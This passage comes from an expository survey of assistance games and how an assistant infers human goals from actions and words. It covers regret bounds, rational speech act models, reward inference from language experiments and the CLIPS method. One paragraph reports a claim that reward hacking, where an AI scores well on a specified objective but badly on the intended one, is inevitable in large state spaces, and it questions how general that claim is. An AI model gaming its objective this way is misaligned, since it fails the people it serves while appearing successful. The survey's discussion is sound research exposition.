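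The same change means the planner need not assume that the human is perfectly rational. It can replace the maximum with any rule that assigns each action a probability based on how much reward it would lead to. A human modelled this way can make mistakes, but she still takes the assistant's plan into account, unlike a human whose policy the modeller fixed in advance.

The optimal solutions can include codes that a user would have to learn. In one kitchen game, the human adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot infers from it that she wants a sandwich.

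### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A planner of this kind computes both policies in one place, whereas a real human and assistant have to arrive at theirs separately. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse this problem in the repeated game described earlier. They measure the players' shortfall by what they call assistance regret:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward the players earned).

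The players' benchmark is α times what the best fixed pair, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, where α is the fraction 1 − 1/e from before. If that pair would have earned 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 5,057. Under either rate given earlier, T^(3/4) in general or T^(1/2) with a shared table, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The run time is polynomial in the numbers of goals, actions and rounds.

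Trying every pair of policies would take too long. With 4 goals, 3 human actions and 4 assistant actions, the human has 3⁴ = 81 policies and the assistant has 4³ = 64, which makes 5,184 pairs. With ten of each, there are 10²⁰ pairs.

The proof avoids this search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu, where each human action is an order and the assistant's response is what she gets. The human's best policy is to order whatever suits her goal, so the algorithm only has to search over menus, and the small example has 64 of them. Adding an item never makes a menu worse, because she can ignore it, but a new item adds less when the menu already has more good ones. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and fast methods can find a menu with at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value.

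Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first look for a good fractional menu, in which one human action might bring one response with weight 0.3 and another with weight 0.7. This is much easier than finding a good real menu. Their algorithm then turns the fractional menu into a real one by drawing a response for each action at random according to the weights, which can lose some of the value. Suppose that ten human actions each put weight 0.1 on a response that suits a certain goal. The fractional menu gets full credit for that goal, but the chance that at least one of the ten draws gives a suitable response is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With more actions and smaller weights, this chance falls towards 1 − 1/e.

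The algorithm described so far chooses both players' policies. The players can be separated if the human runs this joint algorithm herself, follows her half of its output, and changes policy only rarely. The assistant keeps a separate record for each human action, learns which response to it has been earning the most reward, and adapts when the human's policy changes. The regret is then at most that of the joint algorithm, plus whatever the assistant loses while adapting and a small allowance for unlucky runs. Most of the burden falls on the human, because the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives.

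With a shared table, the assistant doesn't need trial and error to catch up. Whenever the human changes policy, she plays a random string of actions that the two agreed on beforehand to signal an announcement, then spells out the assistant's new policy. With three human actions, four assistant actions and 10,000 rounds, the signal takes 17 actions and the announcement takes 4. The assistant learns from the announcement how to interpret her from then on, but not what her current goal is.

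No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some randomised polynomial-time algorithm never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and has at least a fixed positive probability of answering yes when the correct answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in RP, but nobody has proved it.

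The hardness proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In the matching assistance game, the elements are goals, and each set contains the goals that one assistant response satisfies. The human has k signals, which give no reward themselves. Suppose there are 200 goals, 50 responses and 5 signals. The assistant can attach only one response to each signal, so the players must find which of about 2.1 million combinations of five responses satisfies the most goals. In general, it is NP-hard to tell whether some choice of k sets covers every element or every choice leaves out almost 1/e of them. An efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish these cases.

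In the same one-round game, the assistant's best policy is easy to find if the human's policy is fixed. For each signal, the assistant averages each response's reward over the goals the signal might indicate, and picks the response with the highest average. The full problem is hard because both policies must be chosen together.

### How message length affects the bounds

These results treat a message as one more human action. The run time is polynomial in the number of actions, but the number of possible messages is exponential in their length. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ five-word messages. A computer that processed a billion messages per second would need almost 12 days to go through them once, and about 32 years for six-word messages. Most of these strings are not sensible English, but the number of sensible ones also grows exponentially with length.

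The bounds on regret also become useless. Even with a shared table, the bound includes a term proportional to the number of human actions times the number of assistant actions times √T, where T is the number of rounds. The players can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is informative only when it is below T. With five-word messages, that takes more than 10³⁰ rounds, ignoring constants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that a better analysis might reduce the dependence on the number of actions. But their assistant also learns about each human action separately, so what it learns from "one cherry pie for Alice" doesn't help it with "a cherry pie for Alice". An assistant that knows English can generalise from one to the other, but the bounds don't account for this.

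The hardness result no longer applies when there are at least as many free messages as goals. The corresponding maximum coverage problem allows as many sets as there are elements, so one can solve it by choosing, for each element, a set that contains it. In the example with 200 goals and 50 responses, a planner could give each goal its own message and find the best response to each with 10,000 comparisons in total.

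The players would still have to agree on a code, a problem the hardness proof does not cover. There are 24 ways to match four messages to four goals, and about 3.6 million ways to match ten messages to ten goals, so two strangers without a common language are unlikely to pick the same code.

If there are fewer free messages than goals, the original difficulty can return. Giving each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible buildings its own message would require messages of up to 134 words from a 1,000-word vocabulary. If a user will type only five words, many buildings have to share a message, and the players must again choose which responses to make available.

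The paper's guarantees assume that the goals for all rounds are fixed before play begins. If an adversary can instead choose each goal after seeing how the earlier rounds went, a shortage of messages matters here too. With five goals but only four messages, the adversary can hold the players to an average success rate of 50%, while the best fixed pair would have succeeded at least 80% of the time. In a real conversation, later requests also depend on earlier answers, but few users choose them to defeat the assistant.

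*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the human can state her whole reward function in a single message, which the assistant understands perfectly. The interesting question is then what the assistant should do before the message arrives. But such a message contains one number for every state of the world, so for one of Malik and colleagues' kitchen games it would contain about 10 billion numbers.

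### How much communication agreement takes

Even players with unlimited computing power may need to exchange a lot of information. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much. The model has N agents, each a human or an AI system, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible situations. The agents start with different beliefs about which situation they are in, and they take turns announcing the score they expect. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

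Nayebi proves that in some cases, the number of bits N agents must exchange to agree on M objectives to within ε grows at least in proportion to M N² log(1/ε), whatever method of communication they use. This is a mild requirement for one human, one assistant and one objective, since reducing ε from 1/10 to 1/1,000 only triples the bound. But the bound also grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and Nayebi concludes that developers cannot encode all human values and should agree on a short list instead. The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary requests need this much communication.

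There is also an upper limit for agents with unlimited computing power. They can always reach agreement within a number of messages that grows no faster than

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Ignoring constant factors, two agents with one objective, 1,000 situations and ε = δ = 0.1 need at most 4,000 + 1,280,000 messages. The first term bounds the number of messages needed to reach a common prior, which CIRL assumes the agents share from the start.

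The limit is far higher for agents with bounded computing power, who have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling. Nayebi gives an example with two agents, a common prior and very loose tolerances, in which the agents' messages must also roughly resemble those of perfect reasoners. In this example, the limit on sampling and evaluation steps is a number with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, and another might be much faster.

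Nayebi proves that sampling can be slow when the agents' beliefs differ about a very rare situation, and infers that reward hacking (scoring well on the specified objective but badly on the intended one) is inevitable in large state spaces. For bounded agents, however, the theorem covers one family of methods and uses a specially constructed example, so it does not establish such a general conclusion.

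It is also unclear how these results carry over to an assistance game. There the human knows the goal and the assistant has to learn it from her, whereas Nayebi's agents only have to end up with similar expectations, which could all be wrong. Nayebi's agents also know which situations the others can tell apart, which is a lot to assume of a user and a chatbot. Finally, the agents exchange single numbers. A sentence can convey more per turn, but the lower bound still applies, because it is measured in bits.

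### Shortcuts in practical systems

Practical systems usually solve an easier problem. Most often, their designers fix the human model, so the planner chooses only among the assistant's actions. In the example with four goals, this leaves 4 options per step instead of 324.

The remaining POMDP can still be too difficult for standard methods. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for their Minecraft game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but it did not help the simulated human at all. While the assistant is unsure which building the human wants, even a well-chosen block will sometimes be wrong and lose reward, so the assistant learned to place few blocks or none. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, uses tree search instead.

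Another shortcut is to plan as if all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. This is called the QMDP approximation. The planner solves one ordinary Markov decision process for each goal to find Q(s, a; θ), the value of taking action a in state s if θ is the goal. The assistant then picks the action with the highest average value under its belief:

Σ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ), summed over all goals θ.

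Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend this method to two players. In the first step, the human and the robot choose their actions while the robot is uncertain about θ. From then on, the planner treats them as a single decision-maker who knows θ. The approximation is exact if both players can independently work out which action goes with which goal, because the human's first move then reveals θ.

In other games the assumption can lead to poor decisions. Suppose the robot has made Alice's crust and now needs to know the filling. Under QMDP, it expects to know her choice at the next step whether or not it asks. If asking slightly reduces the reward and waiting does not, it will wait at this step and every later one.

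QMDP can still be useful for keeping several goals reachable. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for that goal. In some problems, the fastest plan for the most likely goal would have made another likely goal unreachable. QMDP was safer in these problems because it kept both goals reachable. In one problem where the assistant had inferred the human's goal inaccurately, QMDP failed, while the random draws sometimes led to useful help.

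Designers can also replace the full set of goals with a short list of candidates. Updating a belief over ten goals takes little computation, however many goals are possible. But a goal that is not on the list has probability zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Even if the user states such a goal clearly, the assistant cannot infer that the user has it until it is added to the list.

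## How the assistant infers a goal from words

When an assistant hears a message m, it updates its belief about the human's goal using P(m | θ), the probability that a human with goal θ would send m. An assistant that knows English can tell which goals the message fits. But a person can usually describe the same goal in several ways, so the assistant also needs a model of how people choose their words. The best known is the rational speech act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012.

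### Why she said "blue"

Suppose a user wants one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. She can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and the assistant at first considers the three objects equally likely. She says "blue". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through this example in three steps.

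They begin with a literal listener, L₀, who knows what the words mean but doesn't consider why anyone would choose them:

L₀(θ | m) ∝ P(θ) × (1 if m is true of θ, otherwise 0).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the last step is to rescale the results so they sum to one. This listener rules out the green square and gives each blue object a probability of 1/2.

The speaker, S₁, chooses her words for their effect on the literal listener:

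S₁(m | θ) ∝ exp(α [ln L₀(θ | m) − C(m)]).

Here C(m) is the effort of saying m, and α controls how reliably she picks the best word. If α = 1 and words take no effort to say, she says each word with probability proportional to its chance of leading the literal listener to the right object. If she wants the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she wants the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so she says each with probability 1/2.

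The pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(θ | m) ∝ P(θ) S₁(m | θ).

| What the user wants | Chance that she says "blue" | Literal listener's belief | Pragmatic listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener thinks the square is more likely because someone who wanted the circle would probably have said so. In the assistance game, S₁ is the human model and L₁ is the assistant's updated belief.

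The size of the effect depends on assumptions about the speaker. If she is more careful, with α = 3, the probability the assistant assigns to the square rises to 0.82. If "circle" takes effort to say, with a cost of about 0.69, she is equally likely to say "blue" for either blue object, and the probability returns to 0.5. The prior also matters. With α = 1, hearing "blue" multiplies the odds of the square against the circle by 1.5, so if the circle was initially twice as likely as the square, the circle remains the better guess.

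Goodman (2018) presented a test of this model on people. One group of 263 participants bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue", and 206 others bet on which word a speaker would use. To measure the prior, the researchers asked another 276 people to guess which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word. The model's predictions closely matched the bets (R² = 0.98). However, the games involved only three objects and a couple of words, so they were much simpler than an ordinary request.

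### Choosing words for their results

The speaker in this model only wants the listener to identify an object. The human in an assistance game wants a good outcome, and some misunderstandings matter more to her than others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, therefore give the speaker a different objective, the reward she can expect from what the listener does next:

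U(m) = Σ π(a | m) R(a; θ), summed over the listener's actions a.

Here π(a | m) is the probability that a literal listener takes action a after hearing m. For example, a user might want the blue square mainly for its colour, with the right colour worth 0.9 to her and the right shape 0.1.

| Word | Chance of getting the blue square | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 0.95 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0.55 |
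| "circle" | 0 | 0.90 |
| "green" | 0 | 0.10 |

"Blue" and "square" identify the blue square equally well, but "blue" has a much higher expected reward because a listener who guesses wrong will pick the blue circle instead of the green square. Even "circle", which doesn't describe the object the speaker wants, has a higher expected reward than "square".

Her choice of word is therefore also evidence of what she cares about. Suppose the assistant already knows that she wants the blue square, but not whether colour or shape is worth the 0.9. If it expects her to choose words with probability proportional to exp(5U), she is 7.4 times as likely to say "blue" if she cares more about colour than if she cares more about shape. Starting from even odds, the assistant becomes 88% sure that colour matters more. It can use this estimate the next time she wants something and there is no blue square.

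### Instructions and descriptions

How much the next time matters depends on how long the assistant will act without further guidance. Sumers and colleagues study this with a game about picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its pattern, which the speaker knows and the listener doesn't. The speaker can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". The listener then picks one mushroom from each of H patches, but the speaker can see only the first patch. Her objective is

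U = (1/H) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in later patches).

Suppose green is worth 2, blue −2, spotted 1 and striped −1, while red and solid are worth nothing. The visible patch has a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. Each later patch contains three of the nine possible types at random. Applying their rules for a literal listener gives these average rewards per mushroom:

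| Message | This patch (H = 1) | Later patches | Average for H = 2 | Average for H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best for a single choice, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and the listener picks at random in the others. When the listener has four choices, the best of these messages is about green mushrooms, even though the visible patch has none. So an assistant benefits most from instructions under close supervision, but more from descriptions if it will work alone for longer.

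The researchers tested this with 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists and produced 2,772 messages in total. They chose their messages from menus, knowing whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three further patches. Of the participants, 96 used both kinds of message, and they favoured instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

An assistant usually doesn't know how far ahead a speaker is thinking. Sumers and colleagues built a pragmatic listener that infers this together with the reward. It treats an instruction as evidence that the speaker is thinking only of the current patch, so it generalises cautiously. On new patches, this listener earned 0.94 on average after one message, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that was told the true horizon earned 0.93, slightly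 less than the one that inferred it, because the participants did not follow the theory exactly. Someone who knew all the values would have earned 1.75, far more than any of these listeners earned after one message.

The participants were also more truthful than the theory predicted. In the example above, falsely saying "spotted is worth 2" would raise the reward in the visible patch from 0.77 to 0.99, because the listener would choose the spotted mushroom more reliably. A speaker who cares only about reward should therefore exaggerate, but participants regularly preferred the true statement. An assistant could thus learn more from people's descriptions than it would by assuming that speakers care only about reward.

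### What a request reveals about wider preferences

Real requests often combine instructions and descriptions in the same sentence. If a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", she is choosing a flight and also suggesting that the airline matters to her. If that flight happens to be expensive, an assistant that looks only at her choice might conclude that she likes expensive flights. An assistant that also considers her wording can infer that she may have accepted the price to fly with JetBlue.

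Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model this with a speaker who has two ways of choosing a message:

S₁(m | θ) = w P_action(m | θ) + (1 − w) P_reward(m | θ).

The listener models the speaker as a mixture of two behaviors. With weight w, the speaker picks the best flight under her preferences θ and chooses words that distinguish it from the other flights on offer. With weight 1 − w, she describes her preferences without regard to those flights. After each message, the listener uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ, and it carries that belief into the next round.

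Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages by pairing online workers for 813 games. One worker received a random set of preferences over eight flight features and wrote freely to the other, who had to pick the right flight from three. In later rounds with new flights, the second worker could guess or ask for another message. Guessing correctly earned more than asking first, so the first worker had a reason to write messages that would also help in later rounds.

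The researchers then measured how often each version of their model picked the user's favourite from three new flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The flight she seems to be asking for | 52.8% |
| What her words say about her preferences | 57.8% |
| Both, with equal weight | 59.1% |

For comparison, a model that knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others would be right 60.2% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the words, and combining them with the chosen flight added only 1.3 percentage points. The words helped most in early rounds, when users mentioned their strongest preferences. Users often repeated the same preferences in later rounds, while each new choice of flight gave evidence about all eight features.

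These figures come from the 91 games in which the two workers had communicated best, so messages from less skilled pairs might give the model less information. The model also couldn't determine whether a message like "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" expressed a general liking for JetBlue or just identified one cheap flight. Accuracy rose to 62.9% when the researchers used whichever single source worked better in each round, but choosing that source requires knowing the right answers.

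### Learning from unrestricted feedback

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the mushroom study's researchers, let people say whatever they liked. In each of ten levels, a learner steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A teacher who could see the values then sent chat messages. Among 104 human pairs, 63% of the rounds contained evaluation ("good job"), 34% contained description ("I think yellow is bad") and only 6% contained an instruction about what the learner should have done ("top left would have been better"). Teachers mostly described at first and moved to evaluation as the learner improved. An assistant that understood only commands would have missed most of this feedback.

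The researchers built three artificial learners. The literal learner extracts a positive or negative sentiment from each message and identifies the features the message is about. "Good job" is about the features of the objects the learner has just collected, while "yellow is bad" is about the feature yellow. The learner then adjusts its estimates of those features' values to fit the sentiment.

The pragmatic learner adds two rules. It treats a message with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as approval. It also lowers its estimates for features the teacher didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what is important. These rules give some of the effect of pragmatic reasoning without modelling a speaker who compares alternatives. The third learner is a small neural network that the researchers trained on the human games to predict the values directly from the message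 and the robot's actions.

They then paired 148 new participants with these learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The two simple rules closed most of the gap between the literal learner and the human learners. The humans also had the advantage of seeing their score after each round, which they could use as a clue. The network had only 388 training rounds after the researchers balanced the data, and it misread rare phrasings such as negative descriptions. Its result is therefore weak evidence about today's language models, which learn from far more text.

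### When the human expects interpretation

The speakers in these models address a literal listener, but the assistant is pragmatic. A user who knew this could say less and rely on the assistant to infer the rest. The assistant should then expect her to say less, she should expect that, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, resolve this regress for assistance games by looking for a pair of policies that are consistent with each other.

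Their human chooses action aᴴ with probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)),

where s is the state, b is the robot's belief, aᴿ is the robot's current action and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. Q is the total reward the pair can expect from then on, so it includes the benefit of a better-informed robot. The robot uses the same formula as its human model when it updates b. But Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on Q, so a solution has to satisfy both at once. Fisac and colleagues compute it backwards from the end of the game. They call the human pedagogic because she considers what the robot will learn, and the robot pragmatic because it expects her to.

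In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits on her second turn. A robot that takes her actions literally learns too little from this and fails to complete the recipe. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes, the pairs completed the right one this often:

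| How reliably the human picks the best action | Literal robot, human who ignores what it learns | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The human was simulated by a program that behaved as the robot expected and couldn't speak. A robot that expects teaching can misread a person who isn't teaching. With a person who could say "soup", the robot wouldn't need most of this reasoning, but it would still need some to work out anything her words left unclear.

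### A ceiling on passive inference

Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a senior thesis at Princeton, proves that a robot which assumes the human acts as if alone can sometimes learn only so much from her, however rational she is. The paper by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac gives the formula. Suppose the robot sees an action that is one of k equally good choices for her true goal θ and one of n for a rival goal θ′. If she always acts optimally, its belief in θ becomes

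n b(θ) / (n b(θ) + k b(θ′)),

which is below 1 whenever the rival had any probability to begin with. In the block game described earlier, starting at the side is the only good move for the side-only shape (k = 1) and one of two for the mixed shape (n = 2). This is why a prior of 1/4 rises only to 0.4.

The same limit applies to a listener who assumes that the speaker picks any true word at random. Two words are true of the blue square and two of the blue circle, so k = n = 2 and hearing "blue" doesn't help the listener choose between them. The speaker in the RSA model can remove this limit. As α grows, she always says "circle" for the blue circle and "green" for the green square, which leaves "blue" and "square" for the blue square, so every word identifies one object.

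Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for an optimal policy pair under two conditions. No action can be a best signal for more than one goal, and signalling must not prevent the human from getting the best possible outcome. Checking both conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

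The result also assumes that the human acts on very small advantages. To choose her signal, she imagines a passive robot that makes some random mistakes. Suppose each correctly placed block earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and the side-only shape has a prior of 1/4. If the imagined robot is fairly erratic (β = 1), the right signal gains her 1.04 points on average when she wants the side-only shape and 0.56 when she wants the mixed one. If the robot is much more consistent (β = 10), both gains fall to about 0.04. A perfectly rational human still chooses the right signal, but a real person might not notice such a small difference. The researchers checked their results by calculation and did not test them with people.

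### How many steps of reasoning?

RSA usually stops after one or two rounds of mutual reasoning. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows that such models approximate the result of continuing until neither side's policy changes. In the three-object example, the belief that "blue" means the square rises from 0.6 to 0.64 after a second round and 0.65 after a third, approaching 2/3. The number of rounds matters less here than how careful the speaker is, since raising α from 1 to 3 moved the belief from 0.6 to 0.82.

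Users also differ in how far they reason. If the assistant thinks this user is equally likely to just say any true word, "blue" should raise its belief in the square only to 0.55. Wang and colleagues prove that small differences between the two sides' priors or word meanings cause only small changes in the fully worked-out policies. The proof doesn't cover large differences, such as a user who has never heard a word the assistant expects her to know. They also find that models that stop after one step can be much more sensitive to mistakes about the other side.

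### What else could she have said?

A pragmatic listener draws conclusions from what the speaker didn't say, so it needs a list of the things she could have said. The three-object example changes considerably with this list:

| Messages the assistant thinks she could choose from | Belief in the blue square after "blue" |
|---|---|
| The four single words | 0.60 |
| The four words, plus "blue square" and "blue circle" | 0.56 |
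| The four words without "circle" | 0.33 |

In the last row the conclusion reverses, because a user who wants the circle has no choice but to say "blue".

Ordinary language allows far too many alternative messages to list. Sumers and colleagues avoided the problem in the mushroom study by offering menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. Lin and colleagues let people write freely, but their model compared each message only with a fixed set of short messages from the training data. They left out any that contained digits, so the set lacks the phrases a user is choosing among when writing "the $64 one".

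### What the speaker can see

The speaker chooses her words based on what she sees, which may differ from what the assistant sees. If the green square is hidden from her, "square" and "circle" would each identify one of the two objects she sees, while "blue" would describe both. Hearing "blue" should then leave the assistant's probability that she means the blue square at 0.5. If the blue circle is hidden from her instead, she can only mean the blue square. An assistant that wrongly assumes she sees everything would give the blue square a probability of 0.6 in both cases.

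*Show or Tell?* (2020) examines this problem in a teaching game where objects' values depend on their colours and shapes. Some teachers saw the same colours and shapes as the learner, while others saw only the values. Demonstrations suffered less than explanations when teachers couldn't see the colours and shapes, which is one reason for an assistant to consider a user's actions along with her words.

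Speakers also consider who will do what. Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021), in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, asked students to help a partner reach one of five items on a grid, either by naming a single feature or by going there themselves. Each step cost money. In one set of trials, a signal such as "circle" could fit both the target and another item, but a barrier made the other item hard for the partner to reach. Participants seemed to reason that they would have fetched the other item themselves if it had been the goal, so "circle" had to mean the target. They chose such signals 91% of the time when the barrier was near the partner and 77% when it was near the participant.

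A simulated RSA speaker rarely did this (0% and 18%). In its model, the partner might go to either matching item, so the barrier made the signal score worse. The result suggests that an assistant should consider which tasks the user would leave to it, though only 21 students remained after exclusions and the partner was a program.

### Language models as listeners

A language model can learn from text what people usually mean by their words, so it doesn't need a list of alternatives or a formula for how the speaker chooses among them. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) contrasts this approach with RSA and describes the evidence for it as mixed. Some studies found pragmatic abilities in language models, while others found that the models weren't pragmatic enough without examples. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much more capable.

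Newer tests go beyond picking out objects. *CEI* (2026) is a benchmark of indirect speech, such as a remark meant as a request, and of other meanings that depend on the social situation. *PILAPS* (2026) tests several kinds of pragmatic inference in two languages. *PragReST* (2026) proposes training the ability directly by reinforcing a model's own counterfactual reasoning, the kind a listener uses when asking why the speaker didn't say "circle".

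A model that does well on such tests may still infer goals poorly in an assistance game, where the human always knows something that the assistant doesn't. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) finds that language models struggle to communicate cooperatively when knowledge is unequal in this way. An assistant also has to estimate how likely its interpretation is to be right, and a test with one right interpretation per sentence may not measure that.

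*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a game that comes closer to this. A speaker reveals one feature of a target object per turn, and the listener replies with the set of objects it still considers possible. The two players win when only the target is left, preferably in few turns, and lose if the listener rules it out. With the three objects from before, a listener that hears "blue" could drop the blue circle and finish at once. But if it is only 60% sure that the target is the blue square, it would lose four times in ten, whereas keeping both blue objects would take one more turn and always win.

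## Reading instructions together with actions

A person's actions often clarify an ambiguous instruction. If Alice carries a tray towards a closed door and says "Can you get that door?", the assistant can tell which door she means from where she is heading. The listeners in the previous section relied mostly on the speaker's words and on what else she could have said. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lance Ying and colleagues built an assistant that also considers what the speaker is doing. They describe their method, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Inverse planning means working backwards from someone's behaviour to the goals for which that behaviour would be a good plan.

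Their game lets the human send a message at any step, and it defines goals more simply than CIRL does. A goal is a set of acceptable end states, such as every state in which Alice has the yellow gem. The players try to reach one of these states at the lowest total cost before time runs out. Alice knows the goal and the cost of each action. The assistant knows neither for certain, so it can consider several possible sets of costs as well as several goals. This is useful when Alice asks for more or less help than the quickest division of the work would require.

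Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix a model of the human instead of looking for an optimal policy pair, so the assistant's problem is a POMDP. An optimal pair would be hard to compute and might assume people have more strategic skill than they do.

### A human who plans for both players

The main test world is Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle. The human wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The assistant can fetch keys, pass them to the human and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems.

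The human in the model first works out a joint policy, a rule for what both players should do to reach her gem. It gives each pair of actions a probability

π(aᴴ, aᴿ | s) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ)),

where Q is the cost the players can expect to pay, starting with those actions, until they reach the goal. Cheaper pairs of actions are more likely, and β controls how reliably she favours them. The assistant doesn't know β, so it considers 33 values from 1/8 to 32.

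She then does her part of the plan and expects the assistant to do the rest. She doesn't think about what the assistant believes or how it will interpret her, so this model avoids the regress that Fisac and colleagues had to resolve.

At each step, she speaks with a fixed probability. When she does, she looks ahead along her plan and lists the actions worth mentioning, which in this world are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors. She chooses up to three of them at random, combines them into a command and puts it into English. If her plan is for the assistant to bring her Key 2, the command might be "you hand me a key, and the key is red". This leaves out which red key she means. Unlike the speaker in the rational speech act model, she doesn't choose her words to prevent misunderstanding.

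To interpret a sentence u, the assistant works out how likely she would be to say it under each hypothetical plan π:

P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) P(c | π), summed over the possible commands c.

The plan determines P(c | π), and a language model supplies P(u | c). The researchers prompt the language model with 18 commands and their English versions, followed by the command c, and take the probability it assigns to u, the sentence the human said. "Can you pass me the red key?" is far more probable after a command to hand over a red key than after a command to unlock a blue door. The researchers could use a model with just 6.7 billion parameters because it only has to estimate how people phrase commands, without processing the map or inferring the goal.

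### One ambiguous request

In one test problem, there are three red keys on the map when the human says "Can you pass me the red key?" The numbers below are illustrative, and they assume one plan for each gem. The assistant starts with equal belief in all four gems and updates it by

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(her steps | θ) × P(her words | θ).

| Gem | Key her plan needs | Chance of her steps | Chance of her words | Belief from steps alone | Belief from words alone | Belief from both |
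|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Red (Key 2) | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 43% | 50% | 85% |
| Red | Red (Key 4) | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 7% | 50% | 14% |
| Blue | Blue | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 43% | under 1% | 1% |
| Green | None | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

Her words fit the yellow and red gems equally well, because both plans include handing over a red key. She has been walking towards both the yellow and blue gems, so her steps fit those two equally well. Only the yellow gem fits both her words and her steps.

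The assistant then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, using the QMDP rule described earlier with costs in place of rewards. Suppose that if it goes for Key 2, the remaining cost is 10 if she wants the yellow gem and 18 if she wants the red one, and that for Key 4 these costs are 20 and 9. Leaving out the two unlikely gems, the expected costs are about 11 for Key 2 and 18 for Key 4, so it fetches Key 2. With her words alone, the expected costs would have been almost equal, at 14 and 14.5. In the actual test problem, CLIPS also inferred that she wanted Key 2 so that she could reach the yellow gem.

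CLIPS treats the human's request as evidence about her plan rather than as an order to follow exactly. In another problem, the human asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, so CLIPS picks up both.

### Why the assistant ignores its own past actions

The joint policy also gives a probability to each of the assistant's own actions, but using those as evidence of which gem she wants can mislead the assistant. Suppose it stood still for three turns before the request because it didn't know which gem she wanted. The plan for the green gem needs no key, so the assistant would have nothing to do and would wait with a probability of, say, 0.9 per turn. Under the other plans it would go to fetch a key, so it would wait with a probability of only 0.1 per turn.

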